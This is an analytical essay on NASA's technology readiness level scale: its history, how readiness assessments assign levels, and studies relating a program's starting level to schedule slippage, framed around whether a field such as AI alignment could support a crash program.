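# Technology readiness levels as a test of whether a field can support a crash program

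## The nine levels and the idea of a crash program

A technology readiness level is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and by level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. NASA began the scale in 1974, and defense departments, other space agencies and private companies have since adopted it. The grade matters most when a sponsor wants a result by a certain date and someone must judge, before funding starts, whether the field can deliver it.

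### Crash programs

The most demanding request of this kind is for a crash program, which is a large, concentrated effort to reach a defined technical goal by a fixed date. Dictionary.com's entry for *crash program* is a little looser and covers hurried work on any "pressing problem", with or without a deadline. But without a deadline, the sponsor can wait for the technology to mature, so its readiness is a much less urgent question.

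President Kennedy had asked whether astronauts could land on the Moon in late 1966, a year ahead of plan. In October 1962 NASA's administrator, James Webb, replied that the late-1967 target already assumed "a vigorous and driving effort" but was not a crash program, while late 1966 would take "a crash, high-risk effort" (NASA, 1962). Contractors would have to do heavy work on subsystems very early, on a schedule with no room for a significant test or flight failure. They would test all the rocket's stages in parallel, develop alternative components side by side in case one performed poorly, and use extensive overtime and multiple shifts. The earlier date would add about $900 million to NASA's $3.7 billion for fiscal year 1963 and $800 million to the $6.2 billion planned for 1964.

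Webb put the chance of meeting a target date that far off at no better than fifty-fifty, but he called the odds of a landing within the decade excellent. Astronauts landed in July 1969, within the decade but well after both targets. NASA had picked a difficult date and scheduled the work against it to keep the effort moving, and no one could treat the date as a forecast until later in development. By Webb's estimate, a sponsor who treats a management target like this as a prediction will be wrong at least half the time.

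"Can you do it by then?" folds together questions that have separate answers:

- How mature is the technology today? This is a matter of record: what have engineers built, and under what conditions did it work?
- How hard is the rest of the way? Two technologies with the same record can have very different amounts of work left.
- Does anyone know the underlying science? If not, engineers may be unable to say what they should be building.

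A readiness level measures only maturity. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, defines a level as essentially "a description of the performance history" of a system or component, and has assessors estimate the difficulty of further progress separately. The scale mostly takes the science for granted. It starts after someone has observed the basic principles, and there is no level 0 for a field still looking for them.

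Engineers drew these distinctions before they had a scale. In April 1961 the rocket engineer von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, answered Kennedy's questions about beating the Soviet Union in space. He thought "an all-out crash program" could land a crew on the Moon in 1967 or 1968, and he compared the kinds of rocket that might do it. The principle of the nuclear rocket was clear enough (a reactor heats liquid hydrogen, which expands through a nozzle), but its technology was in "early infancy", and he ruled it out for the big booster. Nobody had built solid-fuel rockets of the necessary size either, but he saw no need for major breakthroughs there. The remaining jobs he listed were to prove that a rocket assembled from segments works, find a way to inspect it for cracks, and work out how to ship and launch it. Engineers had by far the most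 experience with liquid-fuel rockets at high power, and he recommended adding a new, larger one. A grade for maturity alone might have put the nuclear rocket and the giant solid rocket fairly close together, but a planner with a 1967 deadline would have needed to know how different their prospects were.

### From seven levels to nine

The scale grew out of the flight readiness review, which checks that a vehicle is fit to take off. Héder (2017) writes in *From NASA to EU* that planners of a space station suggested a *technology* readiness review in 1969, to assess whether engineers could develop the proposed vehicle. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989.

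The scale was meant to improve the handoff of technology from NASA's researchers to its missions. Research groups tried out new concepts, but too often the next mission did not use them. NASA's managers compared successful and failed transfers and found that in the successful ones, the researchers had brought the technology close to flight readiness. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988 conference paper, published in a journal in 1989), in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, proposed a common set of grades for researchers and mission planners. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, quote its motive as "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about what counted as proof. By then, NASA also wanted to develop some technologies before any mission had asked for them. These technologies had no mission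 flight on which they could be proven, so NASA needed another way to describe their progress.

The seven levels replaced four vaguer labels (basic research, feasibility, development, demonstration) and ended with a system validated in space. Sadin and his co-authors required different levels for different technologies. Electronics could fly at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while propulsion had to reach level 6 and preferably 7.

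John Mankins, also of NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s. The scale now distinguishes a prototype that has worked in space (level 7), a finished system that has passed its tests (level 8) and a system that has completed a mission (level 9). *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes each level, usually with an example, and gives its rough cost. The table below combines his definitions and costs with the descriptions in *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering requirements.

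A breadboard is a rough unit that shows function only and can lie flat on a laboratory table. A brassboard is closer to the final product in form, and engineers design it to run in simulated conditions of use. A prototype represents the final product in form, fit and function. A laboratory environment reproduces none of the conditions of use, a relevant environment reproduces the ones that stress the technology, and the operational environment is where the system will actually work.

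| Level | Definition | What exists by then | Cost to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Published research behind the idea | Very low; science budgets pay |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | A written case for a use, still speculative | Very low; science budgets pay |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and laboratory results that bear out the main predictions | Low |
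| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in a laboratory | A rough working unit | Low to moderate; probably several times level 3 |
| 5 | Component or brassboard validation in a relevant environment | A better unit with realistic supporting parts | Moderate; probably several times level 4 |
| 6 | System or subsystem prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A high-fidelity prototype that deals with all critical problems of scale | A fraction of level 7 on the ground, nearly the same if the test must be in space |
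| 7 | System prototype demonstration in the operational environment | A high-fidelity prototype at work in the real setting | A significant fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | Actual system complete and qualified by test | The final product in its final configuration | Typically the highest of all |
| 9 | Actual system proven in a mission | The final product with a record of operation | Less than level 8 |

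The steps between levels differ greatly in cost. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who reviewed the company's projects in 2008 and found that most had reached level 6 before the company committed 10 percent of the total funds. A program at level 6 of 9 can therefore still have 90 percent of its spending ahead of it.

### One instrument, 1989 to 2021

Terrain relative navigation, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed for NASA, determined the Perseverance rover's position as it descended to Mars. A camera photographs the ground during the descent, and a computer matches the pictures against an onboard map. The Lander Vision System, the half of the system that does this, operates for 25 seconds, starting about 3,960 meters up, according to JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars*. Cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not escape covered much of the landing site, according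 to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* reports that the spacecraft had to land within 60 meters of its selected target.

*Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) gives the year and the evidence for each level. The technology reached level 1 in 1989, when a study for a Mars sample-return mission explored ways to land precisely. It reached level 2 in 2004, when a team answering a NASA call for proposals formulated the concept of terrain relative navigation and described how well it should perform at various bodies in the solar system. It reached level 3 in 2005, when researchers showed by analysis and experiment that a program could match features in descent images to images taken from orbit.

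The team reached level 4 in 2007 with data from a sounding rocket, a small research rocket, on a flight meant to imitate a Mars landing. After the flight, they ran the algorithms on the recorded images and motion data, and the performance matched predictions. By 2013 engineers had reached level 5 with a version that ran in real time in the laboratory, on prototype computing hardware connected to an off-the-shelf camera and motion sensor. The short-range results scaled well to the distances expected at Mars.

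For level 6, the team took the completed prototype out of the laboratory and tested it on a crewed helicopter, which flew over a wide variety of scenes. For level 7, they mounted it on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically. Unlike the helicopter, the rocket used the prototype's position estimates to find its landing point, and it succeeded twice. Beauchamp and Frerking date both levels to 2015, the year the team published the results, but the rocket flew in 2014 and climbed 325 meters, according to JPL's *NASA flight program tests Mars lander vision system*.

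The level 7 grade is debatable. Mankins wrote that a level 7 demonstration must take place in space, and Beauchamp and Frerking define the operational environment of flight equipment as space or the planet. The rocket flights, a few hundred meters above the Earth, meet neither definition. A strict assessor would probably have held the system at level 6 until much later, but the people who built it had good reasons to think they had learned most of what they needed from the flights. Both positions are sensible, which suggests how much judgment grading requires even where the definitions are most concrete.

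Level 8, in 2020, required the actual flight unit. Engineers finished it, put it through environmental tests and delivered it for installation in the spacecraft. Another helicopter test matched the simulations, which NASA describes as covering thousands of landings in all possible landing conditions. The system reached level 9 on February 18, 2021, when it worked during the descent to Mars.

Pinpoint landing took 32 years to climb the scale, and spent nearly half of them between levels 1 and 2, when it was little more than an idea. Other technologies have moved much faster. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that a NASA project manager quoted in NASA's short history called "almost meteoric". A technology's level alone doesn't show how long it will take to mature, so someone who knew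 in 1989 that pinpoint landing was at level 1 could not have told from the scale whether it would be ready in 1996 or 2021.

### The scale outside space programs

The scale spread to weapons first. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, applied NASA's levels to a set of weapons programs and attributed most of the extra cost and delay to immature technology. Olechowski and colleagues report that the Department of Defense required the levels in all its new procurement programs from 2001, and its suppliers had to learn them too. The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and the International Organization for Standardization issued a standard for space systems in 2013. The European Union then wrote levels into many funding calls under its Horizon 2020 research program, in fields from nanotechnology to energy. Olechowski and colleagues found users at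 BP, the tractor maker John Deere and Google's consumer electronics business.

Mankins (2007), in *Technology Readiness Assessments*, describes the scale as "discipline-independent". Héder thinks nobody has established that, and his history mostly describes what was lost as the scale's use spread. The separate thresholds for electronics and propulsion disappeared. NASA had deliberately overlapped its research programs, with basic work running through level 4 and focused projects starting at level 3, but the European calls tended to set hard boundaries. NASA and the Department of Defense had written guides for determining a technology's level, while the European rules applied the scale to fields that had no such guide. One European scheme typically offered grants of one to two million euros to take a technology from level 6 to level 9, which Héder estimates costs at least ten times as much.

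He also noticed that the European planners left out failure. Under its 1991 plan, NASA expected to end projects worth 15 to 20 percent of its basic technology budget every year to make room for new ones. In Héder's illustration, if 5 percent of technologies drop out at each of the eight steps, 66 percent of the ideas at level 1 reach level 9. If 20 percent drop out at each step, 17 percent reach it. A sponsor with a deadline therefore has reason to start with several candidates, much as NASA planned to do with Apollo's components if Kennedy chose 1966.

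Héder worked from policy documents, and hardly any of the Horizon 2020 projects bound by the new rule had finished when he wrote. The documents are good evidence that the rules lost content, but he could not yet measure whether that loss made the results of European research worse.

Héder's most far-reaching objection concerns fields where the conditions of use change. Space is essentially the same environment from one decade to the next, so a system proven there stays proven, but the environment in which software is used changes. His example is SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a message so that a recipient can detect tampering. SHA-1 was as proven as software gets, but computing became cheap, and by 2015 an attacker could produce two messages with the same fingerprint for around $100,000. SHA-1 itself had not changed, and the scale has no level for a technology that was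 once at 9 and no longer works. Héder concludes that a level for information technology is meaningful only together with a named environment and a date. Beauchamp and Frerking report that NASA's best-practices guide no longer includes software levels, which were not standard among software developers, although *NPR 7123.1D* still describes all nine for software.

AI alignment is one of the fields with moving conditions. It is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and checking that it does. An alignment technique is a method meant to do either, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or inspecting its internal computations for signs of some other aim.

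## How an assessment assigns a level

A technology readiness assessment is a review that identifies the new technologies in a planned system and grades each one from evidence. Two public manuals, both published in 2020, describe the procedure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wrote its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* for the whole federal government, with advice from more than 180 experts. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* covers the agency's own projects.

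One of NASA's examples shows most of the procedure. A camera designed to work in orbit has a 3-meter telescope, a detector, a cooling unit and control electronics. Engineers have brought everything to level 6 except the telescope's mirror assembly, where the distance between two mirrors has to stay constant to within a fraction of a micrometer. Launch will shake the mirrors, and temperature changes will bend the structure that holds them. So the team builds the mirrors and their supports at full scale, subjects them to both stresses, and checks whether the distance stays constant. If it does, the mirror assembly reaches level 6. Until then the whole camera stays below level 6, because NASA doesn't rate a system higher than its least mature new part.

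A real program has many more parts than this, and each step leaves room for argument.

### Picking the critical technologies

Assessors usually start from the program's work breakdown structure, a chart that divides the end product into smaller and smaller pieces of hardware, software and work. Programs already need this chart for budgeting and scheduling, and since it covers the whole system, a reviewer can use it to check that nobody has skipped a part. Department of Energy assessors use flow diagrams instead for the department's waste-treatment plants, because those plants run a continuous chemical process.

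The next job is to decide which parts need a grade. GAO calls a technology critical if it is new, or old but used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. The most common version of this definition came from the Defense Department, whose own assessment guidebook now dates from February 2025. GAO has also collected screening questions from several agencies. A technology becomes a candidate if the answer is yes to at least one question in each of two groups:

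- *Technical.* Is it new, modified or used in a novel way? Will it have to outperform its original design, or work in a different system or environment? Could it interfere with the systems around it?
- *Programmatic.* Are its requirements uncertain? Does it directly affect something the system must do? Could a poor understanding of it hurt cost, schedule or performance?

A technology easily qualifies as a candidate for the list of critical technologies. GAO accepts that an overlong list diverts money and attention from the technologies that need them most, but it seems to consider omissions worse, since a program can't plan for a risk it never listed. Familiarity is a common reason for omissions. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the technologies in the Crusader, a new artillery system. The Army had also failed to identify all the critical ones, partly because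 it had worked with some of them for so long. The Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia class, a plan for 12 ballistic missile submarines costing $126 billion, left out several technologies that GAO thought critical. Congress therefore may not have known the full technical risk as it committed more money.

Some companies grade every component instead of choosing which ones are critical. A consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that oil and gas operators list "every nut and bolt" in a spreadsheet, and one BP project had levels for more than 500 components. This is safe but slow, and it makes the few risky items hard to spot among hundreds of routine ones. The defense contractor Raytheon grades only critical technologies, but its engineers have to look for new ones whenever the system's design changes.

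NASA narrows the list of parts differently, by sorting them into new technology, standard engineering and heritage (hardware that has already flown in comparable use). If engineers have measured how a material behaves over some range of temperatures, they can design a new structure for that range by calculation, and NASA counts it as standard engineering. The same structure would be new technology on the surface of Venus, because nobody has measured how the material behaves there.

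### The relevant environment

The technology's developer and its customer first agree on what the technology must do and where it must work, so that assessors have a standard to grade it against. At low levels a rough description is enough, such as a general class of missions. From level 6 on, NASA's assessors normally want the requirements of a specific mission.

The relevant environment includes only the conditions that stress the technology, so a good test depends mostly on choosing those conditions well. NASA's example for level 5 is a 6-meter space telescope whose mirror unfolds in petals and operates at 30 kelvin (about -243°C). Engineers were unsure how well a petal would perform optically in the cold, which depended mainly on its material. So they made 1-meter mirrors from different materials, each representing a single petal, and tested them at 30 kelvin. They then picked a material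 and extrapolated the result to the full-sized mirror.

From level 4 up, NASA requires a device to work in the test and its measured performance to match what the engineers' analysis predicted. A prototype that works for reasons nobody anticipated hasn't fully passed. The match matters because a ground test reproduces only some of the conditions of use, and engineers rely on their models for the rest. A correct prediction is evidence that the models are good enough for this purpose.

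Technologies that wear out need further work. At level 4, the team identifies what limits a part's life. At level 5, it works out by test or simulation how the part fails, and at level 6 it verifies that the part can withstand those effects. Full life tests can wait until level 8.

GAO's assessors then review the test reports to find out who ran each test, how the test conditions differed from real use, how the results compared with expectations, what went wrong, and whether the test was repeated enough times for the results to be statistically significant. They also interview the people who ran the tests. If there is too little evidence, they ask for more. If the test article or the test conditions were too unrealistic, they can decline to assign a level, though GAO says this is unusual.

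The assessment then combines the levels of the individual technologies into one level for the system. GAO and NASA both use the lowest level in the group, not the average. NASA also caps any component tested in isolation at level 5, however well it performed. Going higher normally requires a test of the assembled system or subsystem. NASA allows level 6 without that test if every new component has reached level 5 against the system's own requirements, all the connections between components are standard engineering, and analysis shows that the assembled system won't behave in ways its parts didn't.

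The lowest-level rule is cautious, but it can mislead. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, that needed new valves. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they were at level 3, which put the whole preventer at level 3 and alarmed management. But the team could get the valves to level 5 quickly and easily by putting them in a pressure chamber.

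### Why levels 5 and 6 matter most

The step into a relevant environment matters most in an assessment. According to NASA, once a new technology reaches level 6, it carries roughly the same risk as any new design built by standard engineering practice. The team then builds an engineering unit, completes the detailed drawings and qualifies the final product, as it would for any other hardware. GAO also draws the line at level 6, and considers that a technology at that level no longer depends on research funding.

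Most of a program's money may still be unspent at level 6, but the remaining spending is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because engineers have done that kind of work many times and can estimate it from past projects. Below level 5, nobody has yet seen the technology work under the conditions most likely to break it. A sponsor with a deadline should probably care more about this one step than about the rest of the scale, and agencies commonly require level 6 or 7 before starting full development.

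All of this assumes that someone can list the dangerous conditions in advance. Engineers can do that for a mirror in orbit, but it is much harder for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

### Why a proven technology can lose its level

A level describes a technology in a particular use. In NASA's example, an instrument that has worked in low Earth orbit is at level 9 for another mission to observe the Earth but may be at level 4 for a landing on Venus. Its record in orbit shows that it functions, which is roughly what level 4 means, but not that it would work in the heat and pressure on Venus.

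Changing the parts around a unit can lower its level, just as sending it to a different planet can. Olechowski and colleagues reproduce part of a flowchart from NASA's systems engineering handbook, in which an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment gets level 9. If the same unit goes into a different configuration, it drops to level 5, even if the environment is the same. A NASA interviewee wondered whether a level 9 vehicle also drops to a lower level when one piece is replaced with a less mature one. NASA's written guidance implies that it does, but the researchers found no general agreement among practitioners.

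I think the strict reading is the right one for a sponsor, even though it seems harsh on good hardware.

 The Army's mistake with the Crusader was to let experience with a technology in one use stand in for evidence about another.

More evidence can also lower a grade, even when the use stays the same. The Defense and Commerce Departments committed to a new series of weather satellites when only one of the program's 14 critical technologies was mature. Further testing by the contractor showed that one technology was less mature than the program had thought. GAO's experts say a grade stays valid for one to six months, depending on the technology and how fast it is changing.

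### Why satellites get an exception

GAO advises programs to bring their critical technologies to level 7, where a prototype works in its operational environment, before they start developing the full system. It accepts level 6 for space systems because testing a component in space would require a launch, which would be impractical.

NASA treats level 7 as optional. Its projects most commonly go straight from level 6 to level 8, and it flies a separate demonstration only when a trial in space would remove an important risk. The small rover on the Mars Pathfinder mission was one such demonstration.

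The exception is made because of cost. Being hard to test doesn't make a satellite component more likely to work. The exception is probably tolerable because engineers know the conditions in space well and can reproduce many of them in ground facilities, so they learn a lot from a level 6 test. Héder's observation that space hardly changes from one decade to the next supports this explanation. The same leniency would be harder to justify for a technology whose conditions of use are both difficult to reproduce and poorly understood.

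The exception also means that GAO uses "mature" for more than one readiness level. A satellite technology can count as mature before it has left the ground, although GAO expects a ship technology to have worked at sea.

### Closing the gap

If a technology falls short, GAO wants the program manager to switch to a mature alternative, discuss looser requirements with the user, or keep developing the technology under a written technology maturation plan. The plan lists the remaining tasks, their cost and schedule, and the results that would justify each higher level. It also lists the alternatives and the points at which the program would switch to one of them. GAO considers it unacceptable to find a technology immature and then assume it will mature on schedule.

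None of the four initial critical technologies for the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft was mature when the program entered development, but the program had identified a mature backup for each that would still meet the minimum requirements. After a 2006 assessment found the original four immature, the program revised all of them. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and the contractors expected delays of 7 to 14 months. GAO thinks the assessment probably exposed the risks early enough to limit the damage, but nobody can say how the program would have gone with its original choices.

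### How far to trust the grade

Many of the people who assign the levels have a stake in the result. A program manager may need to promise high performance to get funding, and a contractor may be optimistic about its technology before a contract is awarded. GAO has heard anecdotal reports of managers and developers influencing a level under budget or schedule pressure.

Assessments err in both directions. Beauchamp and Frerking list the problems that NASA's guide was meant to fix. Technologists overestimated readiness, while flight projects, which bear the consequences of a failure, were too averse to risk. Review boards graded differently from one call for proposals to the next, and NASA's centers differed from each other.

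Olechowski and colleagues heard similar complaints outside NASA. They interviewed 19 people connected with seven organizations (NASA, Raytheon, BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, John Deere, the power equipment maker Alstom, and Google) and sorted what they heard into 15 problems. Seven concern complex systems, such as how to grade a whole system from its parts. Six concern planning, such as what to do when a technology misses its target level. The other two, the subjectivity of the grades and the imprecision of the scale, bear most directly on whether a grade means anything.

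Assessments can be subjective. A manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology" will inevitably rate its level higher than everyone else does. That person is hard to exclude, since the lead developer of a complex technology often knows it best. The definitions are also imprecise. Words like "demonstration" and "validation" leave open how severe a test must be and what happens if a technology passes some tests and fails others. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the same definition, but one reviewer wanted a specific test and another thought a simulation would be enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale.

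This is good evidence that assessors disagree and why, but not of how often or by how much, because the researchers collected accounts from users and didn't have several teams grade the same technology. Seven of the 19 interviewees were also in the BP group. Where an error falls on the scale matters more than how large the typical error is. When a technology is on the border between levels 5 and 6, a disagreement between two reviewers over whether a simulation counts can decide whether the program goes ahead.

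GAO's main remedy is to have three to five experts from outside the program do the assessment before a major commitment of money. They can be staff of other laboratories, academics or retired specialists. Between these assessments, programs can use cheaper self-assessments. The team may still not be fully independent, because the program manager often recruits it and a small field may have too few qualified people without ties to the program. Where such people are scarce, GAO suggests that an independent board review the team's work. If the program's managers reject a grade, they attach a written dissent with evidence so that the decision maker can see both sides.

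Some agencies use a calculator, a standard set of questions whose answers determine the level. Supporters like that it makes the process repeatable. Critics worry that assessors will answer the questions mechanically instead of thinking, and a repeatable process can still produce the same error each time.

The Navy combined self-assessment with outside review for the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, a pod that disrupts enemy radar. Two contractors built demonstration prototypes and graded their own technologies. In July 2019 an independent Navy team reviewed those grades and the supporting data and confirmed that the technology was available.

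## Does the starting level predict delay?

A sponsor with a deadline wants to know whether a program will finish on time, but a readiness level records what engineers have already demonstrated. Several researchers have therefore compared programs' starting levels with their schedule slippage, the time a program took beyond its first estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. A program estimated at five years that takes seven has slipped by 40 percent.

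On average, programs that start with less mature technology have longer delays. The starting level predicts the delay of any single program much less reliably, and very little of the evidence comes from programs that started below level 4.

### GAO's 23 technologies

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) covered 19 technologies from five weapon programs and four technologies from the carmaker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered a program, then looked at how the program had gone. Programs whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at launch met their targets or were on course to meet them. Defense programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant cost and schedule increases.

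One of these was the Army's Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, or BAT, a weapon that finds tanks and other vehicles by the noise they make. Its five key technologies were at readiness levels 2 and 3 when the program began. The most important, the acoustic sensor, existed only in paper studies, and the Army didn't build a prototype of it until more than six years later. By December 1998, BAT's development cost had grown by 88 percent and its schedule had slipped by 62 percent.

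The Comanche helicopter did worse than BAT, although its technologies started at slightly higher levels, from 3 to 5. Its cost grew by 101 percent and its schedule slipped by 120 percent. GAO noted that the Army had also changed Comanche's scope, funding and pace to make it affordable, so immature technology explains only part of the delay.

A comparison within Comanche partly avoids this problem. The rotor and the engine entered the program at level 5 and added little to the overruns. The avionics and the infrared sensor entered at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5. All four technologies were in the same program and went through the same budget changes, so this is probably the study's best evidence that the starting level itself matters.

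The study can't show how often immature technology causes delay. Managers graded the technologies after they knew how things had turned out, and someone who had struggled with a sensor for a decade might well remember it as less mature than it seemed at the time. GAO also chose the companies for their record of success, and chose some weapon programs that had run into problems and some that hadn't. It compared levels with outcomes for only four products: BAT, Comanche, a Hughes satellite (level 6) and a Ford Jaguar (level 8). The satellite and the Jaguar had no cost growth or delay. The other three weapon programs were too young to judge.

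The successful products also took a long time. Ford worked on voice-activated controls for over ten years before adding them to the Jaguar's development program in 1995. Hughes put off its satellite for over ten years while its solar cells matured. An official at one of the companies called doing this work before launch "moving discovery to the left". Neither product slipped, because slippage is counted only from program launch.

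This makes good business sense, since a small research team costs much less than a full engineering force waiting for a part to work. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development saves about ten times as much as solving it afterward. But the work before the launch still took ten years, and a sponsor who needs a result by a certain date has to count that time too. A record of no slippage is therefore weak evidence that the technology could have met the date.

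### Twenty-eight NASA programs

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, quantified the relationship between starting level and delay using the starting level, first schedule estimate and final duration of 28 NASA programs. They gave each program one level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and dropping the fraction, so that 4.62 became 4. Averaging grades is doubtful in itself, and it makes these levels different from GAO's, which follow the least mature critical technology.

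The programs started at levels 4 to 8. Mean slippage was 78 percent at level 4, 57 percent at level 5, 20 percent at level 6, 19 percent at level 7 and 7 percent at level 8. The researchers fitted a curve to these averages:

mean slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

Here e is about 2.718, and a result of 1 means 100 percent. On this curve, each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43 percent.

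Average slippage fell by almost two thirds between levels 5 and 6 but hardly at all between levels 6 and 7, a sharp drop that the smooth curve doesn't show. This pattern fits the view that the test in a relevant environment is the important one, but with about six programs at each level, it could easily be chance.

At every level, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. The researchers didn't expect this at levels 4 and 5. They guessed that those programs had built generous margins into their first estimates, but had no data to check. If they were right, slippage partly measures how optimistic the first estimate was. A manager can eliminate slippage by promising a late enough date, without the technology maturing any faster.

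### From the curve to a plan

Dubos and colleagues used the curve to calculate schedule margins, the extra time a program should add to its first estimate. With a margin equal to the mean slippage, about half of all programs would still overrun. To set a safer margin, the researchers needed to know how much slippage varied among programs.

They assumed that slippage at each level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and took its standard deviation to be a quarter of the gap between the smallest and largest slippage. The smallest was always about zero, so only the largest mattered, and they fitted a second curve to it:

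largest slippage = 20.47 × e^(−0.57 × level)

For a five-year plan that starts at level 6, the first curve gives a mean slippage of 29 percent and the second gives a maximum of 67 percent, so the standard deviation is about 17 points. On a bell curve, 80 percent of outcomes fall below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The margin for 80 percent confidence is 29 + 0.84 × 17, or about 43 percent, which extends the plan to about seven years.

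If the same plan starts at level 4, the mean is 88 percent and the standard deviation is about 52 points. The margin is then 88 + 0.84 × 52, or about 132 percent, which lengthens the plan to 11.6 years. The table shows the same calculation for every level in the data.

| Starting level | Mean slippage observed | Mean slippage on the curve | Margin for 80% confidence | Five-year plan with that margin |
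|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 132% | 11.6 years |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 75% | 8.8 years |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 43% | 7.1 years |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 24% | 6.2 years |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 14% | 5.7 years |

Raising the confidence of finishing on time to 95 percent increases the margin needed at level 6 from 43 percent to 56 percent. The researchers estimate that a program that adds 40 percent to its schedule has about an 80 percent chance of finishing on time if it starts at level 6, but only about a 20 percent chance if it starts at level 4.

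I consider these margins rough, and the one for level 4 probably too small. Dividing the range by four to estimate the standard deviation works for samples of about 30, but a sample of six rarely includes the extremes, and its range averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing by 2.5 instead would raise the level 4 margin to about 160 percent and turn the five-year plan into a 13-year one. At level 6 the same correction gives about 51 percent, but the curve there also overstates the average slippage (29 percent, compared with 20 percent in the actual programs), so the two errors work in opposite directions.

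The bell curve is also an assumption, and the researchers said they had too little data to test it. In a 2011 follow-up, Dubos and Saleh found that the time a technology takes to move between levels follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very slow cases. If slippage has the same kind of tail, a sponsor who wants 95 or 99 percent confidence in a schedule would need to allow more time than the bell curve suggests.

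### Why the curve stops at level 4

The sponsor of a young field would want a row for level 2. At that level, the formula gives a mean slippage of 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × 2), or about 270 percent, so a five-year plan would take about 18.5 years on average.

But no program in the data started below level 4, so this number depends on the shape of the curve. Dubos and colleagues chose an exponential because it is simple and they wanted each further level to reduce slippage by a smaller amount. A straight line through the same five averages fits almost as well, accounting for about 90 percent of their variation against 94 percent for the exponential, and it gives 108 percent at level 2. The straight line can't be right everywhere, since it implies that a program starting at level 9 will finish early. Still, the data don't show which is closer at level 2.

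BAT is one of the few programs with a recorded outcome from that part of the scale. The curve gives a slip of about 155 percent for level 3 and 270 percent for level 2, while GAO measured a slip of 62 percent for BAT. The gap is a good reason to place little reliance on a forecast of 270 percent. It doesn't refute the curve, because BAT was an Army weapon, GAO's figure ran only to the end of 1998, and this is only one program.

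GAO took a stricter view in a 2007 statement that Dubos and colleagues quote, saying there was "no way to estimate" how long a satellite would take while its critical technologies were still in the early stages of "discovery and invention". Dubos and colleagues thought their results added nuance to this, and they do from level 4 upward, because a program that starts at level 4 can still get a usable, though very wide, range of dates. GAO's statement still holds for levels 1 to 3.

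### Predicting one program

The exponential curve was fitted to five averages, one for each level, and accounts for 94 percent of the variation among them (R² = 0.94). Averaging removes most of the differences between programs, so the curve could still predict the delay of any one program very poorly. The researchers warned readers not to give the fit too much weight.

*Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) replied with a separate analysis of the same 28 programs. A literature review, *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014), reports figures from Conrow's related papers. Using published data on NASA programs, Conrow regressed schedule change on the readiness level and got an R² of 0.26. He also repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues, adjusting for the small number of data points,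 and got 0.52 and 0.02. With five averages, that adjustment alone would lower 0.94 only to 0.92, so he presumably also fitted the curves differently.

Going by the figure of 0.26, the starting level accounts for about a quarter of the differences in delay between programs. Dubos and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from factors such as the system's complexity and the program manager's experience.

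Both results can be true. An agency that plans dozens of missions can use the averages, because programs that finish early will partly offset those that finish late. The sponsor of a single crash program gets only one outcome, which may be far from the average, and outcomes vary most among programs that start at low levels.

### What a forecast has to assume

El-Khoury and Kenley sort the models by how much they assume about the scale. Each assumption in their list is stronger than the one before:

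- Every technology passes through all the levels, in order.
- Each step between levels has its own typical duration, and the durations don't vary so much that an average is useless.
- The steps within one technology are related, so that one that matures quickly at first will probably continue to do so.
- The number itself measures maturity and risk, so it can go into a formula.

GAO's advice to start with mature technology depends only on the first assumption. A technology at level 2 still has seven steps at which something can go wrong, while one at level 6 has three. The curve from Dubos and colleagues depends on the last assumption, because it treats the difference between levels 4 and 5 as the same kind of quantity as the difference between levels 7 and 8. *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that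 the steps are unequal in size and can vary from one technology to another.

To test the assumptions, El-Khoury and Kenley used the histories of 19 NASA aeronautical technologies, which other researchers had collected in interviews. They calculated the standard deviation of the remaining time to level 9 at each level. It was more than ten years up to level 5, dropped to 5.6 years at level 6, and kept falling after that. They read this as support for GAO's view that level 7 marks the start of low risk.

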